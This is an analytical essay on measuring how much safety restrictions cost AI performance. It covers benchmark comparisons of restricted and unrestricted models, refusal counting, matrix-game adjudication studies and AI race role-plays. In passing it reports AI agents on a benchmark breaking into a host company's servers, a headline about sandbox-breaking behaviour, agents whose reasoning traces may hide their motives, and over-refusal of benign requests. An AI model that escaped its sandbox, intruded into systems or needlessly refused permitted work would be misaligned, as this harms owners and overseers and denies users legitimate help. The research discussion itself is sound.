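# Measuring What Safety Restrictions Cost AI Performance: Role-Play Exercises, Red-Team Exercises and Agent Benchmarks

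## What the capability tax is and what it takes to measure it

The capability tax is the performance an AI system loses on legitimate work because of a safety restriction. A safety restriction is any rule, training, filter, or limit on the system's tools and actions that is meant to prevent harm. For example, a chatbot may have to decline questions about poisons, or a coding agent may be barred from changing a company's live database. Such restrictions also block some harmless work. The chatbot might refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is lethal, even though the nurse is asking in order to stay well below it.

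People deciding how strict to make a restriction want to measure this loss. Automated tests already provide some measurements. It is much less clear that exercises with human players, such as war games and mock cyberattacks, can do so, partly because people use "the cost of safety" to mean several different things.

### From alignment tax to capability tax

The older name for the capability tax is "alignment tax", or sometimes "safety tax", and the idea began as a claim about time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two imaginary projects building advanced AI. One hurries but takes reasonable care to make the AI aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the other takes every shortcut. As the claim is worded on the Alignment Forum, the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer than the other, whichever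 is less.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano tied the idea more closely to performance in a 2019 talk. He credited Yudkowsky and described the tax as the performance lost by insisting on alignment where it conflicts with competence. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry lists the talk as the first recorded use of the phrase. The term soon appeared in technical papers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they wanted a training method without such a tax, because a tax gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

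In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023, Jan Leike distinguished three kinds of alignment tax that had been treated as one. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model aligned enough to release. Leike estimated that this took about nine months for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. His "pretty rough" guess was that the development tax for InstructGPT, the version OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.

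The capability tax is the part of Leike's performance tax that safety restrictions cause. It excludes development time and wages, so a filter that takes a year to build has a capability tax of zero if it doesn't reduce performance once it is running.

### The arithmetic

Let U0 be the system's performance without the restriction and U1 its performance with it. Then:

absolute tax = U0 − U1

relative tax = (U0 − U1) / U0

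If the unrestricted system completes 75 of 100 tasks and the restricted one completes 65, the absolute tax is 10 percentage points and the relative tax is 10/75, or 13.3%. Giving both is useful because the same 10-point drop from a score of 20 would be a relative tax of 50%. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax in the absolute form, as the score before safety training minus the score after it.

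The *Alignment Tax* page on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With "no tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "max tax", alignment destroys all performance. The tax can also be negative. Leike notes that alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores. A restriction may also leave a system better off against an attacker if it happens to block the attack.

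Applying the formula to a real product requires the same system in both conditions, and Anthropic has more or less sold that since June 2026, when it launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, but behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair, which is also one model with and without strong safeguards.

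For the version in between, 5.1, the software blogger paddo (2026) reproduces Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. The benchmark has 66 computer tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, an absolute tax of 5.1 percentage points and a relative tax of 8.4%. The gap amounts to between three and four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, and paddo calls the gap real. It probably is, since Anthropic attributes it to tasks on which its safeguards intervened. But if the two scores are independent, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A paired, task-by-task comparison would be a better test.

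### What a figure has to state

That 8.4% figure applies to one restriction, one baseline, one set of tasks and one scoring method, and may be very different if any of these changes.

Restrictions change fastest. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August update had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. By Anthropic's count, the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 then blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic's footnote to the Terminal-Bench scores refers to "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", so the 5.1 points seem to reflect a filter that the company had already replaced.

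Researchers who can test only the restricted system have trouble establishing a baseline. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) examines whether safety training reduces performance more for speakers of Thai or Korean than for speakers of English. A poor score in Thai could come from the safety training or from the model being bad at Thai, so the researchers compared each model with a copy from which they had removed the safety behaviour.

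Leike uses a different baseline, the raw pretrained model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That would count as a large negative tax, but it mostly reflects how hard raw models are to use. Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. To measure the capability tax, the unrestricted baseline has to be the same system on the same tasks, with only the restriction in question removed.

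The overall tax also depends on the task mix, the proportions in which different kinds of task occur. If tasks of kind k make up a share w(k) of the work, the overall tax is the sum, over all kinds, of w(k) × (U0(k) − U1(k)). For example, if a filter has no effect on ordinary office work but lowers performance on security work by 40 points, the overall tax is 2 points for a firm where 5% of the work is security and close to 40 points for a firm of security analysts.

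Fable 5 was much like this at launch. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. On cyber tasks, however, Anthropic found in its own evaluations that Fable 5 performed about as well as the weaker Opus 4.8. Whoever designs a test or an exercise chooses a mix of tasks, knowingly or not. Yoon and colleagues chose harmless questions that look dangerous, because ordinary test questions rarely set off a model's safeguards. That is a sensible way to find the capability tax where it arises, but it doesn't show the average over a working week.

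Finally, researchers need to state whether they measured the tax in tasks completed, time, money, or results against an opponent. These measures don't convert neatly into one another. If a restriction lengthens a job from 40 minutes to 50, the work takes 25% more time, but output per hour falls by only 20%. Leike proposed a measure close to money: the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the baseline's score. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but counting only the extra answers, as in the two-answer case, gives 30%.

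Plain completion scores can also mislead, because they depend on how the tester counts refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. It scored 75.14% on the firm's overall index when refused questions were passed to Opus 4.8, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the corresponding scores were 93.18% and 55.56%. Neither gap is a capability tax, because all four scores come from the restricted system. Outside testers could not compare it with Mythos 5 because they had no access to that model.

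Because so much depends on the set-up, there is little reason to assume that every restriction carries a tax. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that losses appear under particular training and testing protocols, and it recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. That recommendation seems right, because nobody can judge whether a five-point loss is worth accepting without knowing what the restriction prevented.

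### Why counting refusals is not enough

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines or answers without usable help. It is easy to count, but using it to estimate the capability tax can give a figure that is too high or too low.

Suppose a system refuses 20 tasks in 100 but would have completed only 60% of those. The refusals then lose at most 12 completed tasks. If users get half of those 12 done by rewording the request or doing the work by hand, the 20% refusal rate amounts to a loss of 6 tasks, plus the time the users spent. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which counted refusals in a student cyber-defence competition, points out that autonomous agents may not have these options.

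Counting refusals can also understate the capability tax. On two of the three question sets that Yoon and colleagues used, differences in refusals were much smaller than the tax they measured. When both versions of a model answered, the safety-trained one tended to give fewer usable steps and cover less of the subject, which a refusal count doesn't capture. Their measure is the share of questions on which an AI judge preferred the answer from the copy without safety training. It can show that answers got worse more often in one language than in another, but not how much worse they got.

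### What it costs, what people think it costs, what they will pay

The formula gives the actual capability tax, but it requires measuring performance both with and without the safety restrictions. Many figures cited as the capability tax measure something else.

Some claims about the capability tax are beliefs. When Fable 5 came back in July 2026 after a suspension, users insisted that the model had become dumber, as paddo recounts. An outside tester found that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The users had noticed a real loss but blamed the wrong cause. A survey of them that month would have measured their impressions. Beliefs can also lower performance without the model refusing anything, because someone who expects a refusal may never send the request.

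Other figures describe how large a tax people will accept, which depends on what they get in return and who their competitors are. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before the tax, a tenfold (1,000%) tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might well pay. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also discusses the "safety tax" and says that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to add and reduce general capability only slightly.

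Anthropic openly accepted a capability tax when it brought back Fable 5. It said it had deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were likely benign, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Later updates reduced the tax. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, Christiano distinguished these two responses, getting the tax paid and reducing it. Neither response shows how large the tax is, because a company may accept a restriction either because it has little effect on performance or because the company has never measured the effect.

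### The kinds of exercise

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program or filling in a series of web forms, on which AI agents are scored automatically or by rubric. The tester runs the agent with and without the restriction and compares the results. This method makes it easiest to hold everything else constant, but it involves no people, so it can't capture effects such as a user rewording a refused request or a rival benefiting from the delay.

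In adversarial role-play, people play parties with opposed aims, such as an AI company, its competitor and a government, and respond to each other's moves. An adjudicator, which may be a person, a panel, a rulebook or an AI, decides what each action achieves. Such an exercise can show a cautious company losing customers to a careless one, or a manager dropping a safety rule as a deadline approaches. But often no AI system does real work during the exercise, and then the adjudicator or the rules determine how much a safety restriction reduces performance.

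In a red-team exercise, a red team attacks a system and often a blue team defends it. The computers are usually real or close copies, so most actions succeed or fail without a referee deciding the outcome. If the defenders use an AI assistant, its refusals are real and happen under time pressure. However, these exercises tend not to measure U0, the other half of the formula. To do so, the organisers would need comparable teams with an unrestricted assistant, and teams differ in skill.

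A matrix game is a role-play with very few rules. A player announces an action and argues why it should succeed, the other players may argue why it should not, the adjudicator sets the odds, and a dice roll usually decides the outcome. A player can argue that a safety restriction makes a plan less likely to work, for example because the company's own model will refuse to write the code it needs. If the adjudicator agrees and lowers the odds, the size of the reduction shows how much the adjudicator believes the restriction hurts the plan's chance of success.

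## Matrix games: numbers that come from argument and dice

When an adjudicator lowers a plan's odds of success because of a safety restriction, the plan fails somewhat more often. If an organiser counted the failures with and without the restriction, the difference would look just like a capability tax, but whether it is one depends on where the odds came from.

### A turn, step by step

Suppose one player runs an AI company and wants its coding agent to fix a security hole in a hospital's software, in the hope of winning a contract. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, recommends roughly this order of play:

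1. The player states an action and a measurable effect: the agent repairs the software this month, and the hospital signs.
2. The player gives reasons why this should work, the "pros". The agent has done similar repairs before, and the hospital is in a hurry.
3. The other players give reasons why it might not, the "cons". The agent's safeguards may block work on security holes.
4. A facilitator weighs the reasons and throws out trivial or repeated ones. If no serious objection is left, the action succeeds without a roll.
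5. If there is a real chance of failure, someone sets the odds.
6. The player rolls the dice. The result becomes an established fact that later arguments can build on, and if the action failed, the cons explain why.

Tom Mouat, a British Army major who has run these games since 1988, uses them to produce a believable story that people can learn from. The rules suit that purpose better than they suit measurement. An objection affects the odds only if someone raises it, so if the other players don't know that security work sets off the agent's safeguards, the restricted agent gets the same odds as an unrestricted one. Mouat also allows each player only one action per turn, because choosing the most important one is part of the exercise. Everything else carries on in the background as "business as usual", so players would never roll for a filter that wastes ten minutes of every engineer's day.

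### Wargaming in words

Chris Engle, an American social worker and wargamer, invented matrix games while trying to avoid relying on numbers. He wanted a game in which a player could take the role of a whole country, with its culture, beliefs and view of itself. According to Hayes (1999), people told Engle that only a number-based system would work, and he felt that this missed the point. ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games* describes the original idea as wargaming with words, qualitative rather than quantitative.

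Engle set out the idea of matrix games in May 1988 in *The Nugget*, a British wargaming journal. Cordery (2016), in *28 years later my small part in early ...*, quotes the follow-up article from that July, in which two players give opposing accounts of how an event turns out and argue over which is better. If they can't settle it quickly, a referee decides. Dice soon became the usual way to settle the argument. Engle's *free engle matrix games* describes the common form, in which a player states an action, a result and three reasons, and the referee decides what the player must roll. The "matrix" is the scenario, including the maps, characters and problems that give players their ideas.

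Players had to give reasons for their arguments from early on. Cordery recalls a player whose opening argument was "I win!" It failed because the player did not have three reasons to support it.

### Who sets the odds

Wargamers have long disagreed about how to do step 5. In the Prussian Kriegsspiel of 1824, an umpire worked out results from detailed rules. According to the 2019 handbook of Wargame Developments, the hobby group behind *The Nugget*, this proved too slow, so after 1870 umpires relied increasingly on their own sense of what was likely. The group likes this "free" version because it thinks a ruling on one situation can be more realistic than a table meant to cover them all. It also accepts that every free game is unique and that nobody else can repeat it.

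The modern terms come from the same dispute. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) defines rigid adjudication as letting the rules decide the result, and free adjudication as leaving it to the referees' expertise. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the referees can adapt. Turnitsa classes matrix games as open adjudication, in which the participants discuss the outcome. But a referee still assigns the probability after the discussion, so a matrix game with a single umpire is in practice close to free adjudication.

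Mouat lists five ways of settling an argument. An umpire can decide alone, or the group can talk until it agrees on the outcome or on the odds. A panel of experts can also rule, though Mouat would reserve this for technical questions, such as whether a certain kind of cyberattack is possible. Hobby players mostly use "weighted probabilities", in which the player rolls two six-sided dice and needs 7 or more, adding one to the roll for each strong pro and subtracting one for each strong con.

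For serious policy and analytical games, Mouat prefers estimative probability. After the arguments, everyone picks a card showing the odds they think are right, without discussion, and all the cards are revealed at once. The facilitator takes the median or the most common card, and percentage dice decide the outcome. Players choose without discussion because a crowd tends to estimate better when its members haven't heard each other's answers. Mouat warns that competitive players may vote for whatever helps their own side, and suggests barring them from voting on their own arguments if necessary.

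Both methods measure small effects badly. With two dice, a single con lowers the chance of success from 58% to 42%, however severe the restriction behind it is. The cards are coarse too. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1*, a set made for matrix games, offers 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100%. If participants knew that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and played the nearest cards, they would choose 70% and 50%, so a real loss of 5 points would become 20. If both scores had been five points higher, they would have played 70% for both models and the loss would have disappeared.

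A larger problem is the power of the person who sets the odds. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that wargamers wrongly assume adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are the dominant players. By deciding which moves work, an adjudicator also decides the situation the other players must react to. Downes-Martin adds that the usual methods become unreliable on novel problems, where there is little data or experience. Games about future AI, such as Intelligence Rising, involve problems of this kind.

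Having experts make the rulings doesn't remove the difficulty. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for wargames at the US Naval War College. In Pellegrino's view, experts still follow rules when they make a ruling, but they build those rules from personal experience, and the rules can differ dramatically from one expert to the next. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could say how to repel 20 bombers at sea, because nobody has much experience of it.

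With AI agents, we can often get the odds from repeated tests. Mouat's later slides, *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, list several sources for odds, including a person's record (a marksman who hits the target over 80% of the time), weapon trials and personal judgement. The slides class politics, morale and cyber operations as "unmeasurable" because of human nature or missing data. A coding agent with a fixed task is much more like the marksman, since you can run it a hundred times with the safeguard and a hundred times without. An adjudicator could then base rulings on the results, but the measurement of lost performance would come from the test runs.

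### Fifteen points in, fifteen points out

Suppose the adjudicator uses a 20-sided die. She thinks an unrestricted agent would have a 65% chance of repairing the hospital's software, so its player must roll 8 or more. She gives the restricted agent a 50% chance, so its player must roll 11 or more. The capability tax is then 15 percentage points in absolute terms and 23% in relative terms.

Suppose a researcher sees only the successes and failures, not the target numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 170 rolls per side. Mouat recommends at least six turns per game. With six turns and one such action by the company every turn, each side needs 29 games. The 58 games would take around 200 hours, at three to four hours each. A single pair of games would be weak evidence, because over six rolls each, the restricted agent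 would get more successes than the unrestricted one about a fifth of the time, and the same number about another fifth.

The researcher would end up with an estimate of roughly 15 points, which the adjudicator had in her notes before the first roll. Reading the notes would have been quicker and given the exact figure. More rolls would only make the estimate of the adjudicator's opinion more precise. If the real tax is 3 points, or 40, they wouldn't reveal it, because nothing in the game is connected to a real agent doing the work.

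Real games are messier, because players choose what to attempt. A company that expects its agent to balk at security work may go after a different contract. Its success rate then stays at 65%, so the count of successes shows no tax, even though the company gave up the job it wanted most. The player's decision to change plans is worth recording, and it didn't come from the adjudicator.

### Dstl's criticisms and its fixed-odds game

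Dstl, the UK government's defence laboratory, likes matrix games and runs them often. It also supported the design of the construction kit that the probability cards supplement. Its *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) is one of the more useful critiques of the games. It sets out what goes wrong when people run them in the way Dstl had most often seen and use them for analysis.

Many of the problems with matrix games come from gaps in the players' knowledge. Almost anything can happen in a game, and there may be no data to guide a ruling, so play can proceed on a false assumption that no player can spot. Play also drifts towards the subjects the players know best. In a game about a safety restriction, security specialists would probably raise every blocked security task and forget the nurse asking about drug doses. Matrix games also tend to give all actors equal weight, which exaggerates the importance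 of some roles and understates that of others.

Adjudicators have to rule quickly, and Dstl says that similar actions can get quite different rulings in different games, or even within one. If nobody writes down the reasons, analysts can't tell afterwards why something happened or how easily it might have gone the other way. Confident speakers do well, and the most senior person can crowd out other views.

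Mouat recommends the probability cards as a way to use the wisdom of a crowd, while Dstl warns that they risk reinforcing group-think. I think both can be right. Secret cards stop participants from copying each other, but they don't correct a belief that everyone already held. If all ten participants have read the same complaints about a model's refusals, they may agree closely on a figure that is far too high.

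Dstl's answer is *Contested*, a game it began working on in 2021 and describes as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet fixes each action's chances of success and possible effects in advance. The same action therefore gets the same odds in every game, which would make it much fairer to compare a restricted side with an unrestricted one. Experts and reviewers checked the booklet, and Dstl playtested it extensively.

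The odds are still somebody's judgement. OPAnalytics' *Adjudication*, a set of notes for an Australian military wargaming course, points out that fixed values spare the adjudicator some judgement only by moving it to the game's designer. Dstl says it designed the outcomes to steer play towards some kinds of situation and away from others. If the booklet gave our two agents 65% and 50%, every game would return the same 15-point difference. This would be an improvement because anyone could look up the figure and dispute it.

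### How much rulings vary when an AI makes them

Dstl didn't say how often rulings vary. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, October 2026) measured this for AI adjudicators. Daniel Epstein, who founded the Long Game Project, a wargaming consultancy, took 378 player actions from nine games of one of its AI-refereed exercises. That exercise deals with a real break-in from July 2026, when agents taking one of OpenAI's benchmarks got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players' moves came from a fixed script. Epstein kept every action and die roll the same and changed only the adjudicator, so any change in outcome had to come from the ruling.

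The exercise's rulebook converts a player's own stated odds into a target on a 20-sided die. Each pro adds one to the roll and each con subtracts one, up to a net change of three either way. One con therefore usually lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, compared with 17 for the first con when using Mouat's two dice. In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60% chance and rolls a 10. The rulebook sets the target at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the same action without the rulebook, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

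Epstein compared the rulebook alone (rigid) with an AI judge that could adjust the rulebook's numbers (semi-rigid) and one that set its own numbers (free). He also tried a version of Mouat's estimative method in which the median view of four AI judges from different developers decided. He then had the single judges rule on everything again.

| Adjudicator | Successes out of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change when the same judge rules again |
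|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook alone | 271 | 0 | 0% |
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 258 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 279 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Opus 5, free | 280 | 47 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 251 | 44 | 13.5% |
| Panel of four | 279 | 40 | not re-run |

A judge that started from a rulebook number contradicted itself on 3 to 6% of outcomes, while a judge without one did so on 14 to 16%. Swapping Opus for Gemini changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, and Epstein says nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

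The panel's row shows that it changed 40 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the number of successes rose by only 8. Someone who checked only the overall success rate would conclude that the panel and the rulebook mostly agreed.

Even the total number of successes varies too much between judges for measuring a small performance loss from safety restrictions. When ruling freely, Opus allowed 280 successes and Gemini 251. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and it appeared even though the players did not differ in safety restrictions. An organiser who used one judge for the restricted games and another for the unrestricted ones could easily mistake a difference between the judges for an effect of the restrictions.

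### Which findings flipped

The Long Game Project had published four findings from the exercise, and Epstein worked out what would have happened to each under the other adjudicators, assuming the players made the same moves.

The most robust finding, based on 190 rulings, was that a condition on releasing future agents is adopted. This happened in all nine games under every adjudicator's first set of rulings. The only exception came when Gemini ruled freely a second time, and it happened in eight. The finding that a new generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work is based on only 15 rulings. It occurred in six of the nine games under the rulebook, all nine under the panel, and six to eight under the single judges. Every judge that Epstein re-ran gave a different count the second time, one higher and three lower.

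The other two findings changed less. Outside investigators gained access to the lab's evidence in three games under the rulebook and in two under some of the judges. In eight games, or seven under some of the judges, the investigators admitted that an agent's reasoning traces may not show why it acted, a weakness they shared with the sceptics. Neither change would have reversed the published conclusion.

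Epstein advises counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about the judge. By that test, the most tempting kind of claim about a capability tax is weakly supported. "The safeguard lost the company the hospital contract," for example, would usually rest on a single ruling and a single dice roll.

Epstein had also expected the AI judges to refuse some cases, which would have been a capability tax on the adjudicator. In a pilot, one judge's usage policy had twice blocked an action flagged as touching on biological risk before the judge ruled on the third attempt. But there were no refusals in the main experiment's 3,421 calls or in the 2,213 calls for the re-runs. Two apparent refusals were dropped connections. An exercise about biology might well produce refusals.

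The four AI judges on the panel also never answered "not sure" in 1,511 rulings, although they could. Disagreement among them did not help to identify the fragile rulings either. The correlation between how far the judges differed and whether the outcome departed from the rulebook's was 0.02. By contrast, Mouat's more recent guidance, as Epstein reports it, treats the spread of human estimates as an insight in its own right.

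### What this says about human adjudicators

This evidence is limited because no human wargamer ruled on the 378 actions, though Epstein plans to have two judge 40 of them without seeing the AI rulings. Unsurprisingly, a judge who starts from a given number varies less than one who starts from nothing, and the same is probably true of people. The percentages may not generalize, however, since they come from two AI models, one exercise and one set of prompts.

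Human umpires usually know the state of the whole game, whereas Epstein's judges saw the scenario, the action, the players' resources and their own earlier rulings. People also hear the players argue back, get tired and remember their earlier rulings, which makes it hard to repeat a test with the same umpire. Pellegrino and Dstl both report from experience that human rulings differ. Free human rulings are unlikely to be very consistent, but neither source gives a figure to compare with the 14 to 16%.

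Consistent rulings could still be wrong. Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, and he measured only how much they varied. An adjudicator who gave the restricted agent 50% every time would pass a consistency test and could still be off by 30 percentage points. Averaging many rulings reduces random variation but does not remove an error they share.

### What matrix games are good for

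Matrix games are good at finding performance losses that nobody thought to measure. Burns and colleagues also report a talk in which Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, recommended matrix-style games for exploring topics where nobody yet knows what a model should include, and for discovering connections that existing models lack.

Cordery gives an example from a game about the British war against the Mahdists in Sudan. A Mahdist player argued that a failed Home Rule Bill had brought down the government in London and that the new one had ordered a withdrawal. The British players defeated the argument, but doing so used up their own arguments for the turn, so they couldn't advance. A safety restriction might hurt a company in a similarly indirect way. Its staff might spend a month reassuring a customer whose urgent request the model had refused, or they might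 stop giving the agent security work altogether. A benchmark that scores completed tasks would miss both effects, but once a player has raised them, someone can look for them in real companies.

Dstl also recommends matrix games for eliciting expert judgement and identifying variables for later analysis. For these purposes, the arguments and cards are more useful than the dice. Pellegrino told the Naval War College forum that anyone who focuses on the adjudicated results rather than the players' decisions has an "eye on the wrong ball". According to Epstein, Downes-Martin would go further and treat the reasoning behind the decisions as the main product.

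An organiser studying a particular safeguard could ask everyone for two cards, one with the safeguard and one without, and write down their reasons. Suppose the security engineers' cards imply a tax of 40 points and the managers' cards imply none. The group median would be nearly meaningless, but the disagreement would be worth following up. The engineers may be thinking of tasks that the managers never see, and running the agent on those tasks would show whether the engineers are right.

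## Role-plays of AI companies and research teams

Players in a matrix game can argue that safety will put them at a disadvantage, but they never have to give anything up for it. Some more structured role-plays do require a tradeoff. For example, a company team might have a fixed amount of research capacity and decide each turn how much to devote to safety. In another kind of exercise, real researchers act out their working day as if they had an AI that doesn't exist yet, then estimate how much faster they worked.

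### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-play about a race to build very advanced AI. It began as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

The players form four teams, two governments and two technology companies, typically the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two "policy actions", which can be almost anything, such as poaching a rival's researchers or proposing a treaty. It also divides its AI research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. Some projects make AI more capable and others make it safer.

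Each team commits to its choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep them secret afterwards. A facilitator then works out the results, using judgement, dice and each team's budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, but there are also conditions under which everybody loses. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this stage on the final turn. Each then rolls, and a single unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

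Players have to choose between using their company's capacity for safety and using it to win the race. The facilitators saw companies stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Companies close to winning typically put most of their capacity into basic research, then turned hurriedly to the missing safety technologies. Others tried to get governments to pay for these technologies. In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team ever took that option, even though many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety.

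Some players gave up speed by pausing development before they reached the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this was sometimes a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

### What players accept and what safety costs

These findings concern how much research players will devote to safety, not how much safety requires in reality. The designers decided what the safety technologies are and how much research they take. If the technologies had taken half as much research, companies in the game might have developed them early, without any change in real AI systems.

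It also mostly resembles Leike's development and time-to-deployment taxes rather than a capability tax. To show a capability tax, the game would have to include a company that deploys a system behind a filter and then loses customers because the filter blocks some of their work. A player could propose something like this as a policy action, but the facilitator would have to make up the size of the loss.

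The facilitators also judged how safe an advanced system was, in somewhat different ways. They had helped design the game, ran it, and are three of the paper's four authors. They acknowledge that they steered the stories, both explicitly and implicitly. The fourth author, who had not run any games, organised the exercise in which they collected their impressions. Each facilitator first wrote down answers alone, which made the answers a little more independent, but the three had been sharing lessons for years.

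Their records are also thin. Facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games, and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of them. The claim that no team ever delayed is probably still reliable, since a facilitator would likely remember an exception. The claim about "often deprioritising" safety is much vaguer, and depends on what each facilitator regards as neglect.

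Even a complete record of these refusals wouldn't show how much companies had to give up for safety. Suppose a company thinks its system has a 50% chance of being safe now and an 80% chance after another turn of safety work. If it expects to lose whenever a rival deploys first, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a rival deploying during that turn is below 37.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A company that puts that chance at 40% will deploy immediately, even if the safety work requires no sacrifice beyond the delay.

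The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise in which the organisers can make willingness to slow down part of a player's role. In one game, the scenario made the US government much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected in reality. That government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In another game, China had the cautious role, while the American companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to. China had little to offer a leading rival that didn't share its fears, and the AIs won easily. The games help explore who can make a pause happen. But the organisers decided before play began which government would trade speed for safety, so the games can't measure how much speed a real government would give up.

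### Two working days with an imaginary AI

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described a role-play much closer to ordinary office work. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, acted as gamemaster. A manager and two researchers played themselves, with their current projects, and pretended to have AI agents with a "time horizon" of about 200 hours, meaning the agents would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person that long. The best real models then had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected 200-hour models in 12 to 18 months.

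Everything else stayed as it was in February 2026, so the players still had to email people and wait for replies. Each turn covered half a day and began with a five-minute planning meeting. The players then had ten minutes to simulate five hours of work, typing their own and their agents' actions into a shared spreadsheet. They completed four turns, or two simulated days, in a two-hour session.

For tasks with a clear test of success, the rules gave the agents a 50% chance of succeeding at a 200-hour task and an 80% chance at a 40-hour one. For tasks that were harder to check, Kwa decided how well the agent did. An earlier version gave each task a "messiness" score and used a roll to determine success, but this was too cumbersome for three players who each took 16 or more actions, and the scores were subjective. The players instead made quick judgements and checked them with the gamemaster.

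Most participants estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with February 2026 AI. Kwa warns against emphasising the number, because participants may have been too optimistic about how much they would really get done, and because other teams would get different results.

The players' experience of the work was more informative. Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as somebody had them, so the players spent their time checking results, setting priorities and waiting for feedback. On the second day, one researcher was fully occupied trying to understand what the other two players' agents had built.

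### Pricing a restriction

An exercise like this could put a price on a safety restriction. Kwa notes that going from a 12-hour to a 200-hour horizon is roughly a 17-fold increase. If it makes people three times as fast, and speed grows as some power a of the horizon, then:

17^a = 3, so a = ln 3 / ln 17 = 0.39

Suppose a safety restriction reduces the usable horizon to a fraction r of what it was, for instance because a company doesn't trust its agents to work unsupervised on the longest jobs. Speed then falls by a fraction 1 − r^a. Halving the horizon reduces speed by 1 − 0.5^0.39, or about 24%. With the players' higher estimate of five times, the exponent rises to 0.57 and the loss to about 33%.

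| Horizon left under the restriction | Speed lost, exponent 0.39 | Speed lost, exponent 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 50% | 24% | 33% |
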